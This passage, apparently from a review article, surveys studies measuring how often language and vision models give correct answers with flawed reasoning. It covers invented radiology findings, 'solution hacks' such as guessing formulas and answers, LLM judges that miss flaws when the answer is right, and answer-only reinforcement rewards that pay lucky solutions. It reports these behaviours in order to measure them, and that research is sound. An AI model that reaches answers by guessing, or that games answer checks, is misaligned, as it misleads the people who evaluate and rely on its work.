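Researchers have also studied description errors without separating correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, sorted the errors in models' reasoning about 50 difficult radiology images into three main categories:

- *Perceptual errors.* The model misses a finding, reports one that isn't there, or puts it in the wrong place.
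- *Interpretive errors.* It sees a finding but misjudges what it means, or settles on a diagnosis before considering the alternatives.
- *Communication errors.* Its conclusion contradicts the findings it has just listed.

They also describe four biases that can contribute to these errors. One is sticking with an early guess despite contrary evidence. In one case, the lower end of a ureter had ballooned into the bladder. GPT-5 missed this, reported multiple cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease.

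The published examples come from wrong or only partly right diagnoses, and Datta and colleagues don't say how often each type of error occurred. GPT-5 scored 30% on these images, compared with 83% for radiologists. The error categories apply equally well to correct answers. For instance, InternVL made a communication error when it called a mammogram normal and then put it in category 0.

*Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* (Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for five models on 100 brain and spine cases. Gemini 2.0 was the most accurate, with 35 correct diagnoses. It described the images inaccurately in 35 cases and reported findings that didn't exist in 17. These counts don't show how many of the inaccurate descriptions came with correct diagnoses, so its flawed-support rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

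*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study in which seven models, including Gemini 2.0 again, each read 180 images twice, once with clinical information about the patient and once without. In 74.4% of the 2,520 readings, the model invented a finding or misidentified the type of scan or the body part. Only 17.3% of the diagnoses were correct, so these figures again don't show how many of the correct diagnoses had such errors behind them.

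Two radiologists in that study also judged whether the findings each model described were plausible for its diagnosis, regardless of whether they were in the image. Gemini 2.0's findings were plausible 95.6% of the time, even though about half of its readings contained a hallucination. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that the findings are real, and someone who reads only the text would be unlikely to notice the invented ones.

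*DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the evidence and the diagnosis in separate questions. It found that 12 of 19 models scored higher on diagnosing images than on recognising and describing lesions. On CT scans, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 71% of the diagnoses right but only 28% of the lesion questions. Each image in this part of the benchmark came with only one question, so the scores can't show how often a model diagnosed an image correctly but would have been wrong about its lesion. The lesion questions may also be harder. Some asked about lesions that the researchers had digitally erased, and Gemini scored below chance on the CT version of that task.

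### How physicians' own explanations would compare

There is no physician figure to compare with the flawed-support rate of 35.5%. The nine physicians in the GPT-4V study answered the same quiz, but nobody graded their reasons. Jin and colleagues said they planned to do this in future work. Meddeb and colleagues rated 15% of the neuroradiologists' diagnoses as potentially harmful, compared with 28% to 45% for the models, but they reported description errors only for the models.

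Physicians presumably get some of these questions right for incomplete reasons too. A dermatologist may recognise a rash at a glance and describe it badly, and anyone can reach the right option by ruling out the other four. In a fair comparison, physicians would write the same three sections as GPT-4V, and graders would assess a mix of both sets of explanations without knowing which were GPT-4V's.

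The existing grades also don't measure how much a bad description matters when the diagnosis is right. In one case that Datta and colleagues describe, GPT-5 identified a cyst in the chest but failed to place it in the right atrium of the heart. That mistake might not affect the score on a multiple-choice question about the type of cyst, but it would matter a great deal to a surgeon.

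## Large audits in which a language model is the judge

An audit that uses language models as judges can check thousands of solutions instead of a few hundred. In August 2026, Ren and colleagues published an audit in which three models judged 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The panel looked for shortcuts, which are not always flawed support. It flagged 8.2% of the correct answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that served as a weak reference. The other nine models fell in between.

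### What counts as a shortcut

Ren and colleagues define a "solution hack" as a solution that reaches the right answer but, at an essential step, uses a method that experts would not accept as exercising the ability the problem tests. Under their three tests, outlined earlier, guessing a minor intermediate value is not a hack, because the guess replaces no essential step. Using a different method from the reference solution is not a hack either.

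They sorted the shortcuts into five strategies and a category for the rest. The percentages below are shares of the flagged solutions in each subject, whether or not the final answer was right. There were 682 flagged solutions in all.

| Strategy | What the model does | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a value by repeated calculation instead of deriving it | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
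| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Pattern guessing | Generalises from a few cases without proof | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing | Recalls or invents a formula, then checks or fits it | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes a plausible answer and checks that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

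Many of these are clear cases of flawed support. One model had to find a closed form for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and has 16 as its tenth term. It guessed that the nth term is nα rounded down, estimated α at about 1.6, and settled on the golden ratio, 1.618. But any α from 1.6 to just under 5/3 gives the same seven terms, so they don't support the golden ratio over other values in that range.

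The solution to the problem of the six consecutive primes, discussed earlier, should not count as a hack under Ren and colleagues' own third test, which asks whether the reasoning establishes the answer. They object that the search "verifies only that the discovered candidate matches the given product", but a match is enough because prime factorisation is unique.

This objection doesn't undermine the whole audit, because numerical search and enumeration together make up only about 11% of the 682 flagged solutions. The strategy labels are rough. On 67 solutions that an expert and an early version of the judge had both flagged, the two chose the same label only 48% of the time. But the experts placed only five of those 67 in the two search categories.

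Formula guessing is much more common and can be just as hard to classify. One physics problem asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The model got stuck, remembered that the answer is a parabola, and added a two-line justification. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack. However, two lines are enough for a complete derivation. Let s label points along the rope so that equal steps in s contain equal mass. Because the natural length is zero, the tension is proportional to the rate at which position changes with s. Balancing the forces on a small piece then gives

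$$k\,x''(s) = 0, \qquad k\,y''(s) = \mu g,$$

where k is the stiffness and μ the mass per unit of s. So x is linear in s, y is quadratic, and the curve is a parabola. If the model's two lines amounted to this, the support was sound, however the model came by the answer. If they merely restated it, the support was flawed.

In chemistry problems, finding a compound that fits the data often proves very little, because another may fit almost as well. Asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass, a model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed the percentage and stopped. The nitrate (77%) and the carbonate (87%) don't fit, but the model never checked them. In another problem, the metal makes up 40.0% of the salt. Calcium carbonate fits, but copper sulfate is 39.8% metal, so a solver who accepts the first rough match could easily pick the wrong one.

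The definition also depends on what a question is for. An early version of the audit flagged 75.5% of solutions on a set of questions that mainly test recall, because those questions require remembering the answer. Ren and colleagues advise against using the audit on such questions.

### How the panel worked

First, one model audited each solution: Gemini 3.1 Pro checked those by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude checked Gemini's. The researchers then drew 300 solutions for the doctoral-level experts to label. They deliberately included many suspicious ones, and the first audit had flagged 107 of the 300. One expert labelled each solution without seeing the audit's verdict and later reviewed the label. Because of how the sample was chosen, the 35.2% of solutions in which experts found a shortcut does not estimate how often models take them. The sample also included wrong answers.

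Of the 300 labels, 180 were used to refine the judges' instructions and 120 to test the result. The final panel was GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it flagged a solution if at least two of them called it a hack. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. They missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found and flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had cleared, so the rates must be corrected for judge error.

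A separate, lenient check counted a final answer as right if it was within 5% of the reference answer. One problem in the audit was to find the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model wrote that the maximum for 2m points is "known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2, checked three small cases, and substituted m = 519 to get 537,686. Misremembering the formula as 2m² would have given 538,722, which the check would presumably have accepted too.

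### Results for eleven models

The solutions came from Humanity's Last Exam and from olympiad-style and other contest problems. Joint accuracy here counts the correct answers that the panel did not flag.

| Model | Accuracy | Flagged share of correct answers | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
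| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Ranking the models by joint accuracy changes the order of the top five. GPT-5.5 drops from first to third, Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, ranks first. The six least accurate models keep their positions. The differences at the top are small, and with a few hundred questions per model, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

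Gemini also had an advantage because it was one of the three models on the judging panel. No model judged its own solutions, so only the other two judges voted on a panel model's solutions, and both had to agree to flag one. This rule can never flag more solutions than a majority vote of all three judges would, because two votes are already a majority. Ren and colleagues knew about the problem and used a single outside judge when they compared versions of the same model.

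An earlier test on 300 solutions gives some idea of the size of the effect. At least two of the three judges flagged 29.5% of the solutions, and all three flagged 22.0%. Adding up the shares that both judges in each pair flagged counts the unanimous cases three times, so the three shares must total 29.5 + 2 × 22.0 = 73.5%, an average of 24.5% per pair. The two-judge rule would therefore have flagged about a sixth fewer solutions. Scaling up Gemini's 8.2% to correct for this gives about 10% and a joint accuracy of 39.6%, which is still second. Gemini would fall behind GPT-5.5 only if its flagged share exceeded 13.6%. This is only a rough check, because the effect could be larger among correct answers alone.

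Ren and colleagues conclude that the flagged share of correct answers grows steeply as models get weaker. The two least accurate models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 (28.8% flagged), fit that pattern. The flagged share shows no clear trend among the other nine, whose accuracy ranges from 19.6% to 48.1%. GPT-5.2 got fewer than half as many answers right as GPT-5.5, yet the panel flagged a slightly smaller share of them, although the two-judge rule favored GPT-5.2.

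Weaker models take more shortcuts, but most of those shortcuts lead to wrong answers. The panel flagged 60.4% of all GPT-4.1 solutions, and only about 7% of the flagged ones had the right answer. For Claude Opus 4.7, about 43% of the flagged solutions were right, which is close to the rate for its unflagged solutions.

The share of all solutions that are flagged can therefore be a misleading guide to the share of correct ones. The panel flagged 38.2% of solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.9% of those by Opus 4.7, which Ren and colleagues describe as a step backwards. Among correct answers, it flagged 23.7% for Opus 4.8 and 21.2% for Opus 4.7, and the more lenient rule applied to Opus 4.7.

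### The rise with difficulty

The same caution applies to the paper's most quotable result, that the flagged share was 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, even though the definition of a hack requires a right answer. This makes little difference on the easy problems, because models got 89.1% of them right and the share among correct answers can't have been more than about 2.5%. On the hard problems most answers were wrong, so the share among correct answers could be much lower than 37.4%.

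Ren and colleagues say that the two higher figures pool all eleven models. Yet the eleven models' overall shares average 28.6%, barely above the figure for contest problems alone. The paper's overall figure of 33.2% matches the average for the six models in the original audit, which include the two weakest. The difficulty figures may come from the same six. For the strongest version in each model family, the share still rises substantially with difficulty, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

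The share of solutions flagged doesn't depend only on difficulty. The panel flagged only 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a very hard physics benchmark, but 42% on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest this may be because PHYBench answers are usually formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

These rates exclude ordinary mistakes in a legitimate method. When the researchers ran a conventional step-by-step error checker on 226 correct solutions, it found errors in 85% of the 109 that used a shortcut and 53% of the 117 that didn't. The checker may well have been too strict. But if it was right about even half of the solutions it flagged in the group without shortcuts, about a quarter of the solutions counted as sound in this audit had an error in the working.

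### An audit of small models

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports the highest rates in this area. It audits 10,734 traces from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and its abstract says that 50–69% of correct answers contained "fundamentally flawed reasoning". The tasks were grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and questions that require facts from more than one document (HotpotQA).

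| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

Model judges scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. A trace's score is the average over its steps, and a trace counts as flawed if it scores below 0.8. One wrong step therefore fails a four-step trace (0.75) but not a five-step one (0.80). If each step had an independent 10% chance of being wrong and none were partly flawed, 34% of four-step traces would fail, compared with 8% of five-step traces and 7% of ten-step traces.

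Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8, but does not report the rates at the other cut-offs. A single wrong step fails a trace of up to three steps at 0.7, and a trace of up to nine steps at 0.9. The rate could therefore change a great deal with the cut-off, even if the judges' verdicts on individual steps stayed the same.

The average also ignores how serious an error is, so "fundamentally flawed" is too strong a description of what this score measures. A four-step solution with a harmless slip fails, while a ten-step solution with one fatal error passes.

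How the judges graded is also unclear. The main text lists GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges and describes the three-level scale. But the appendix lists DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models and gives a prompt that allows only a yes or no answer to whether the "context" fully supports a step. A judge following that prompt could reject a true statement because the context did not mention it, which would matter most for science questions that depend on background knowledge.

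A comparison with human readers suggests that the rates are far too high, at least for arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues' experts found errors in 3.5% of correct GSM8K solutions by Qwen and Llama models, whereas Advani's average for GSM8K is 55.4%. The studies' different mixes of models seem unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference.

### Errors that lead nowhere

Longer traces make the problem with averaging worse, because reasoning models try ideas and abandon them. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, had models map which steps in a trace depend on which earlier ones. In the traces of three reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and only 6.0% fed into a correct one. A score that averages over all steps would penalise correct answers for many errors that their arguments never use. (Advani's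 small models write much shorter traces and probably abandon fewer ideas.)

Severity makes a similar difference in *Reasoning Jury* (2026), in which several models jointly assessed solutions to AIME 2026 problems. In nemotron-3-super's traces with correct answers, the jury found an average of 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal. Each trace with a fatal defect adds at least one to the total, so at most 17% of these traces can have had a fatal defect. The share with any defect could be several times higher. Traces with wrong answers averaged 2.31 fatal defects.

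### How multiple choice rewards wrong reasoning

The format of a question also affects how often bad reasoning leads to a correct answer. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave models the same problems in several formats and had people check the reasoning. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 300 story puzzles that each require combining three facts. The last column gives the lowest possible flawed-support rate, which is the rate if every piece of correct reasoning led to a correct answer.

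| Format | Correct answer | Correct reasoning | Minimum flawed-support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five options, correct one listed | 80.0% | 81.7% | 0% |
| Five options, "Something else" correct | 83.7% | 41.8% | 50% |
| True or false, answer true | 67.7% | 59.3% | 12% |
| True or false, answer false | 97.0% | 68.3% | 30% |

A model can reach a wrong result and still choose the correct option. Suppose the right answer is "kitchen" and the question asks whether it is "garden". A model that wrongly works out "office" will say "false" and be marked correct. When the correct option is "something else", any wrong result that isn't on the list also leads to it. For open questions, Song and colleagues set reasoning accuracy equal to answer accuracy, so their study can't show how much flawed support remains when there are no options.

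Newer models also do better when given answer options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 atmospheric science problems, first with four options and then without them, when the models had to write a program to compute the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 61.9% and GPT-5.5's from 80.1% to 53.0%, even though the programs' answers only had to be within 20% of the reference.

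To allow for lucky guesses, Ran and colleagues adjusted the multiple-choice score p to

$$\frac{p-\tfrac14}{1-\tfrac14},$$

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Across six models, the adjusted scores were still 20 to 39 points above the computed ones. Some of that gap came from faulty reference answers, and removing the affected problems reduced it to between 12 and 27 points. Having to write a program probably explains little of the rest for strong models, which did about equally well with and without code on a separate set of problems.

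In their responses, models often calculated the same wrong value as in their programs and then picked the nearest option. Some stated that their result was not on the list. In those cases the answer is right but the calculation behind it is wrong. Ran and colleagues don't say how many such cases there were, and the number can't be worked out from the gap in accuracy, because the two accuracies come from separate attempts.

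The effect also appears outside calculation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of eleven models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 66% to 51% when the options were removed. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options if models finished reasoning before they saw the options. Large models that could reason after seeing them scored well above their open-ended results, because they used information in the options.

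Using that information is sometimes legitimate. If exactly one of four options is right, ruling out the other three proves the answer, and Ren and colleagues explicitly allow this. A model that rejects three values because they have the wrong sign has given a sound argument, even if it could never have calculated the fourth. But if a model calculates 3.1, finds no such option and chooses 3.4, its argument is unsound.

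## How often the judges are wrong, and what that does to the rates

Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models as judges on VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), their set of 1,001 solutions to grade-school and competition mathematics problems. Each solution has the right answer and a flaw they planted. The models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. Claude Fable 5 caught the most flaws, at 83.4%. GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, caught 25.2%.

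The models could do the mathematics, since each solved at least 94.7% of the problems. Each also gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with both wrong working and a wrong answer.

The gap was much smaller for people. The 195 American adults in the study solved 80.8% of their problems and marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. That is a higher share than GPT-5 marked down, but the people saw only grade-school problems, while the models' scores include competition problems, on which the models did worse. The people also marked down about 17% of the sound solutions, compared with at most 9.5% for any model. Presumably they marked down some of the flawed solutions by luck, because the study counted only the grade and not the reason for it.

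### Which flaws the judges missed

Sun and colleagues made the flaws in four ways. They give exact detection rates by type for three open models:

| Planted flaw | What the researchers changed | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Replaced the working with text that merely asserts the answer | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | Deleted a fact from the question but left the solution alone | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
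| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |
| Missing step | Deleted an essential step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |

The frontier models also caught most of the circular solutions. Many of the models struggled with the shuffled ones, and all did poorly at spotting missing steps, where people were close to chance too.

The judges may have been right in some cases. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution says that he had 60 − 20 = 40 miles left after the first stop and so travelled 25 miles between the stops, but it omits the step 40 − 15 = 25. A strict teacher might take off a mark, but nothing in the solution is false and any reader can fill the gap. The graders in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study would have passed it, because their rules did not treat an omitted derivation as an error.

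The shuffled solutions raise a similar doubt. In one, about a man watching a 52-hour show, every sum is correct, but the total for Monday to Thursday comes before the hours for each day. GPT-5.4 gave it full marks, though it called the order "not ideal". This went against the grading instructions, which included an example of a solution in the wrong order that was graded 1. But someone who only wants to know whether the argument supports the answer could put the steps back in order and find nothing wrong.

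A missing premise is a clearer flaw, because the solution then relies on a number with no stated source. The three open models still passed between 27% and 37% of solutions with this flaw.

Missing steps also matter more when the rules require every step. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a formal logic solution that derived "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it, perhaps because they supplied the rule themselves. Doing so was harmless here because the problem contains the rule, but a judge that fills in missing steps could also accept a solution that skips the hardest part of a problem.

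Training models to check steps hasn't solved this. Sun and colleagues tested three models trained to score each step of a solution and one that grades whole solutions. The four caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the planted flaws.

### Whether a right answer sways the judge

Sun and colleagues suspect that the judges work out the answer themselves, find that the solution's answer matches, and then check the working less strictly. To test this, they took flawed solutions that four open models had passed and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the working unchanged. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of these solutions. Changing only the models' internal representation of the answer had a similar effect.

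This shows that the verdict depends heavily on the answer. It is weaker evidence that the right answer had kept judges from noticing the flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer deserves to fail anyway. In one published example, the working consists of empty jargon about "foundational principles" and the answer is an algebraic expression. GPT-oss-20B passed the original solution. After the answer was changed, it failed the solution because one coefficient was wrong, but still did not object to the jargon.

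The judges' written reasoning gives some further support. On the cycling problem, DeepSeek R1 wrote that the solution never used the 15 miles, but still gave full marks on the assumption that the student had used the figure "internally". Sun and colleagues found many such excuses, but they used another model to classify them, and its labels matched those of human readers on only about three quarters of a sample.

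They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell sound solutions from flawed ones. For Qwen3-4B, the probe classified 84% of the shuffled solutions as flawed, although the model itself marked down only 17%. So the model probably had some information about the disorder and passed the solutions anyway. That fits a bias towards right answers, but it also fits a judgement that the order doesn't matter. (The probe results aren't entirely consistent. For GPT-oss-20B, a probe trained on all the solutions did little better than chance on the flawed ones that the model had passed.)

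### What happens when the judge has the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether seeing the reference answer helps judges find natural mistakes, rather than planted ones. Eight judges, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, looked for errors in the 237 physics solutions with and without the answer. On solutions with wrong answers, having the reference answer raised the average detection rate by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with right answers but an error in the working, the rate fell by 8.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so there may have been no real change. The figures for different kinds of error imply that the judges caught about 52% of these 24 cases without the answer and 44% with it. The prompt had warned them that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

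An overall score can hide this failure completely. Yeadon and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses. The judges averaged 0.637 without the answer and 0.796 with it. Now take a simple program that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference. It flags all 83 solutions with wrong answers and none of the other 154. Since 107 solutions contain errors, its balanced accuracy is

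$$\frac12\left(\frac{83}{107}+\frac{130}{130}\right)=0.888.$$

This beats the average judge without reading any of the working, and it misses all 24 of the cases at issue.

In the same data, an audit's result can depend heavily on the choice of judge. Without the answer, the average judge wrongly flagged 34.5% of the 130 clean solutions. Counting the flawed solutions it caught, it would have flagged about 37% of the correct answers, though only 15.6% had flawed solutions. Fable 5 wrongly flagged only 4% of the clean solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly flagged 92%, which alone would put its rate at about 78%.

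In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues changed only the answer given to the judges. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that each solution's own wrong answer was correct. The share the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. Even Fable 5, a strong judge, flagged 83% of these solutions when it had no answer and 19% when it had the false one.

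Some judges overlooked mistakes they had already found. In 177 cases, a judge working without an answer had identified exactly the first false step. The judges passed the solution in 98 of these cases when given the false answer that matched it, but in only two when given the true answer.

The reverse swap produced false alarms. When the judges received a wrong reference answer for 50 clean solutions, the share they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 new flags, the judges blamed a step in the middle of the working where the human and model labellers had found no error.

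Yeadon and colleagues point out that relying on the reference answer isn't irrational if it is known to be correct. But the resulting score mixes checking the argument with checking the conclusion. Ren and colleagues partly avoided this by withholding the reference answer from their judges, though a strong judge may still work it out.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct for them. Suppose that the true flawed-support rate is *r*. The judge flags the flawed answers it catches plus the sound ones it wrongly suspects:

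$$\text{flagged rate} = r\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-r)\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Solving for *r* gives

$$r=\frac{\text{flagged rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

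Ren and colleagues' panel can serve as an example. It caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts that experts had confirmed, a sensitivity of 0.612, and cleared 158 of the 190 solutions that experts had cleared, a specificity of 0.832. GPT-5.5 had 21.0% of its correct answers flagged, so its corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.210+0.832-1}{0.612+0.832-1}\approx 9\%.$$

Correcting for these error rates raises GPT-4.1's flagged share from 44.1% to about 61%. The same correction turns Gemini 3.1 Pro's 8.2% into a negative number, which is impossible. At these error rates, the panel would be expected to flag 16.8% of Gemini's correct answers even if all were sound.

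Correcting for the panel's errors raises some rates and lowers others, because false alarms come from sound answers and misses come from flawed ones. If 10 of 100 answers were flawed, this panel would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 15 of the other 90, for a total of 21. If 60 were flawed, it would catch about 37 and wrongly flag about 7, for a total of 44. The two kinds of error cancel when about 30% of answers are flawed. The panel flags too many answers when the true rate is lower than that and too few when it is higher.

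Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because, in the sample that experts checked, the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. But the experts found shortcuts in 35.2% of that sample, just above the rate at which misses and false flags would cancel out. Shortcuts may be much rarer among a strong model's correct answers, and there the same panel could easily overcount them.

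### Why the corrected figures are uncertain too

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates in the labelled sample also hold for the answers in the audit. There are good reasons to doubt this here:

- *How the sample was chosen.* Ren and colleagues deliberately included many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged. If the panel tended to flag the same ones, its sensitivity in the whole corpus is probably lower than 0.612 and its specificity higher than 0.832.
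- *Who voted.* All the labelled solutions came from the three models on the panel, so the two-judge rule applied to them. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 faced the ordinary majority vote, which probably catches more shortcuts but also produces more false alarms.
- *How hard the problems were.* The panel flagged only 2.2% of the solutions to easy textbook problems. That would be impossible with a false-alarm rate of 16.8% unless a large share of those solutions were flawed, and then the panel would have caught many of them.

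Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the questions were spread evenly over the eleven models, GPT-5.5 had about 154 correct answers. The 95% confidence interval for its corrected rate then runs from zero to roughly 28%, even if the error rates do carry over.

In an appendix, Ren and colleagues use a different correction, based on the share of flagged solutions that experts confirm and the share of cleared solutions that experts reject, rather than on how the judge treats flawed and sound solutions. For the earlier judge and the three strongest models in the original audit, this raised the estimated share of solutions with shortcuts from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics, and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

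This method suits their sample better, because choosing solutions by the judge's verdict doesn't distort those two shares. It is a fair argument that the earlier judge under-counted across all solutions, right and wrong. Its shares may not carry over to correct answers alone, though. Experts found shortcuts in 40 of the 198 solutions that the final panel had cleared, about 20%. Applying the final panel's figures to the correct answers gives:

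| Model | Flagged share | Corrected by sensitivity and specificity | Corrected by experts' view of each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2% | Below zero | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 9% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.8% | 27% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.1% | 61% | 41% |

The second method can never give less than 20%, even for a model with no flagged answers. It would put the easy textbook problems at 21%, which is hard to believe. So neither correction gives a reliable figure for an individual model, and it isn't clear whether the published rates are too high or too low. Experts would have to label a random sample of each model's correct answers to settle that.

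*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can vary with the model being judged. Fiedler scores a judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. With a difference like this, correcting both models' results with the same error rates can be worse than not correcting them at all. One of Fiedler's comparisons ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

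A small denominator also magnifies errors. The denominator for Ren and colleagues' panel is 0.44, so at GPT-5.5's flagged share, a one-point error in the false-alarm rate changes the corrected rate by about two points. With a denominator of 0.09, the change would be several times larger.

### Faulty answer keys

These calculations also assume that the answers marked right are right. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that used it would lose the point even if its working was good.

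A wrong answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong or a wrong answer to be marked correct. Suppose a model truly answers 65 of 100 questions correctly, 10 of them with flawed support, and 16 of the 100 keys are wrong. If the wrong keys are spread evenly, about 10 of the correct answers lose credit. Measured accuracy falls to about 55%, but the flawed-support rate stays near 15% because answers with sound and flawed support lose credit at the same rate. If the model also gives the same wrong answer as the key on three questions, those three count as correct answers with flawed support, and the rate rises to about 20%.

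A judge given a faulty answer key is in much the same position as the judges in the swapped-answer experiment. It is more likely to pass the model's working if the model made the same mistake as the key, and it may report a nonexistent error in a sound derivation if the model's answer is correct.

Faulty questions can mislead even a judge that never sees the answer key. Ren and colleagues found that about 3% of the questions their experts reviewed were faulty. Two of these caused false alarms because a model's attempts to deal with an impossible problem looked like cheating.

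The problem may be worse in other subjects. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify its answer fully.

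The worked solutions supplied with the questions can also be faulty, so correcting the final answers wouldn't fix everything. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic review of the exam, categorizes errors in the questions, answers and solutions separately. The solution errors include missing assumptions and subtle mistakes in reasoning. A judge that uses a faulty solution as its reference could pass a derivation that makes the same mistake and reject one that doesn't.

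## Training experiments on answers and working

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the reference, and training makes the solutions that matched more likely. A lucky solution earns exactly as much as a sound one, so one might expect this training to produce flawed support. (The same worry extends to invented references, which a reward for correct claims alone would never penalise.)

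### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Before reasoning models existed, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022). One version was given five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another was trained to imitate worked solutions written by people. For each version, raters read solutions to 200 problems, all with correct final answers, and looked for a step that was false or that would have to be undone to solve the problem.

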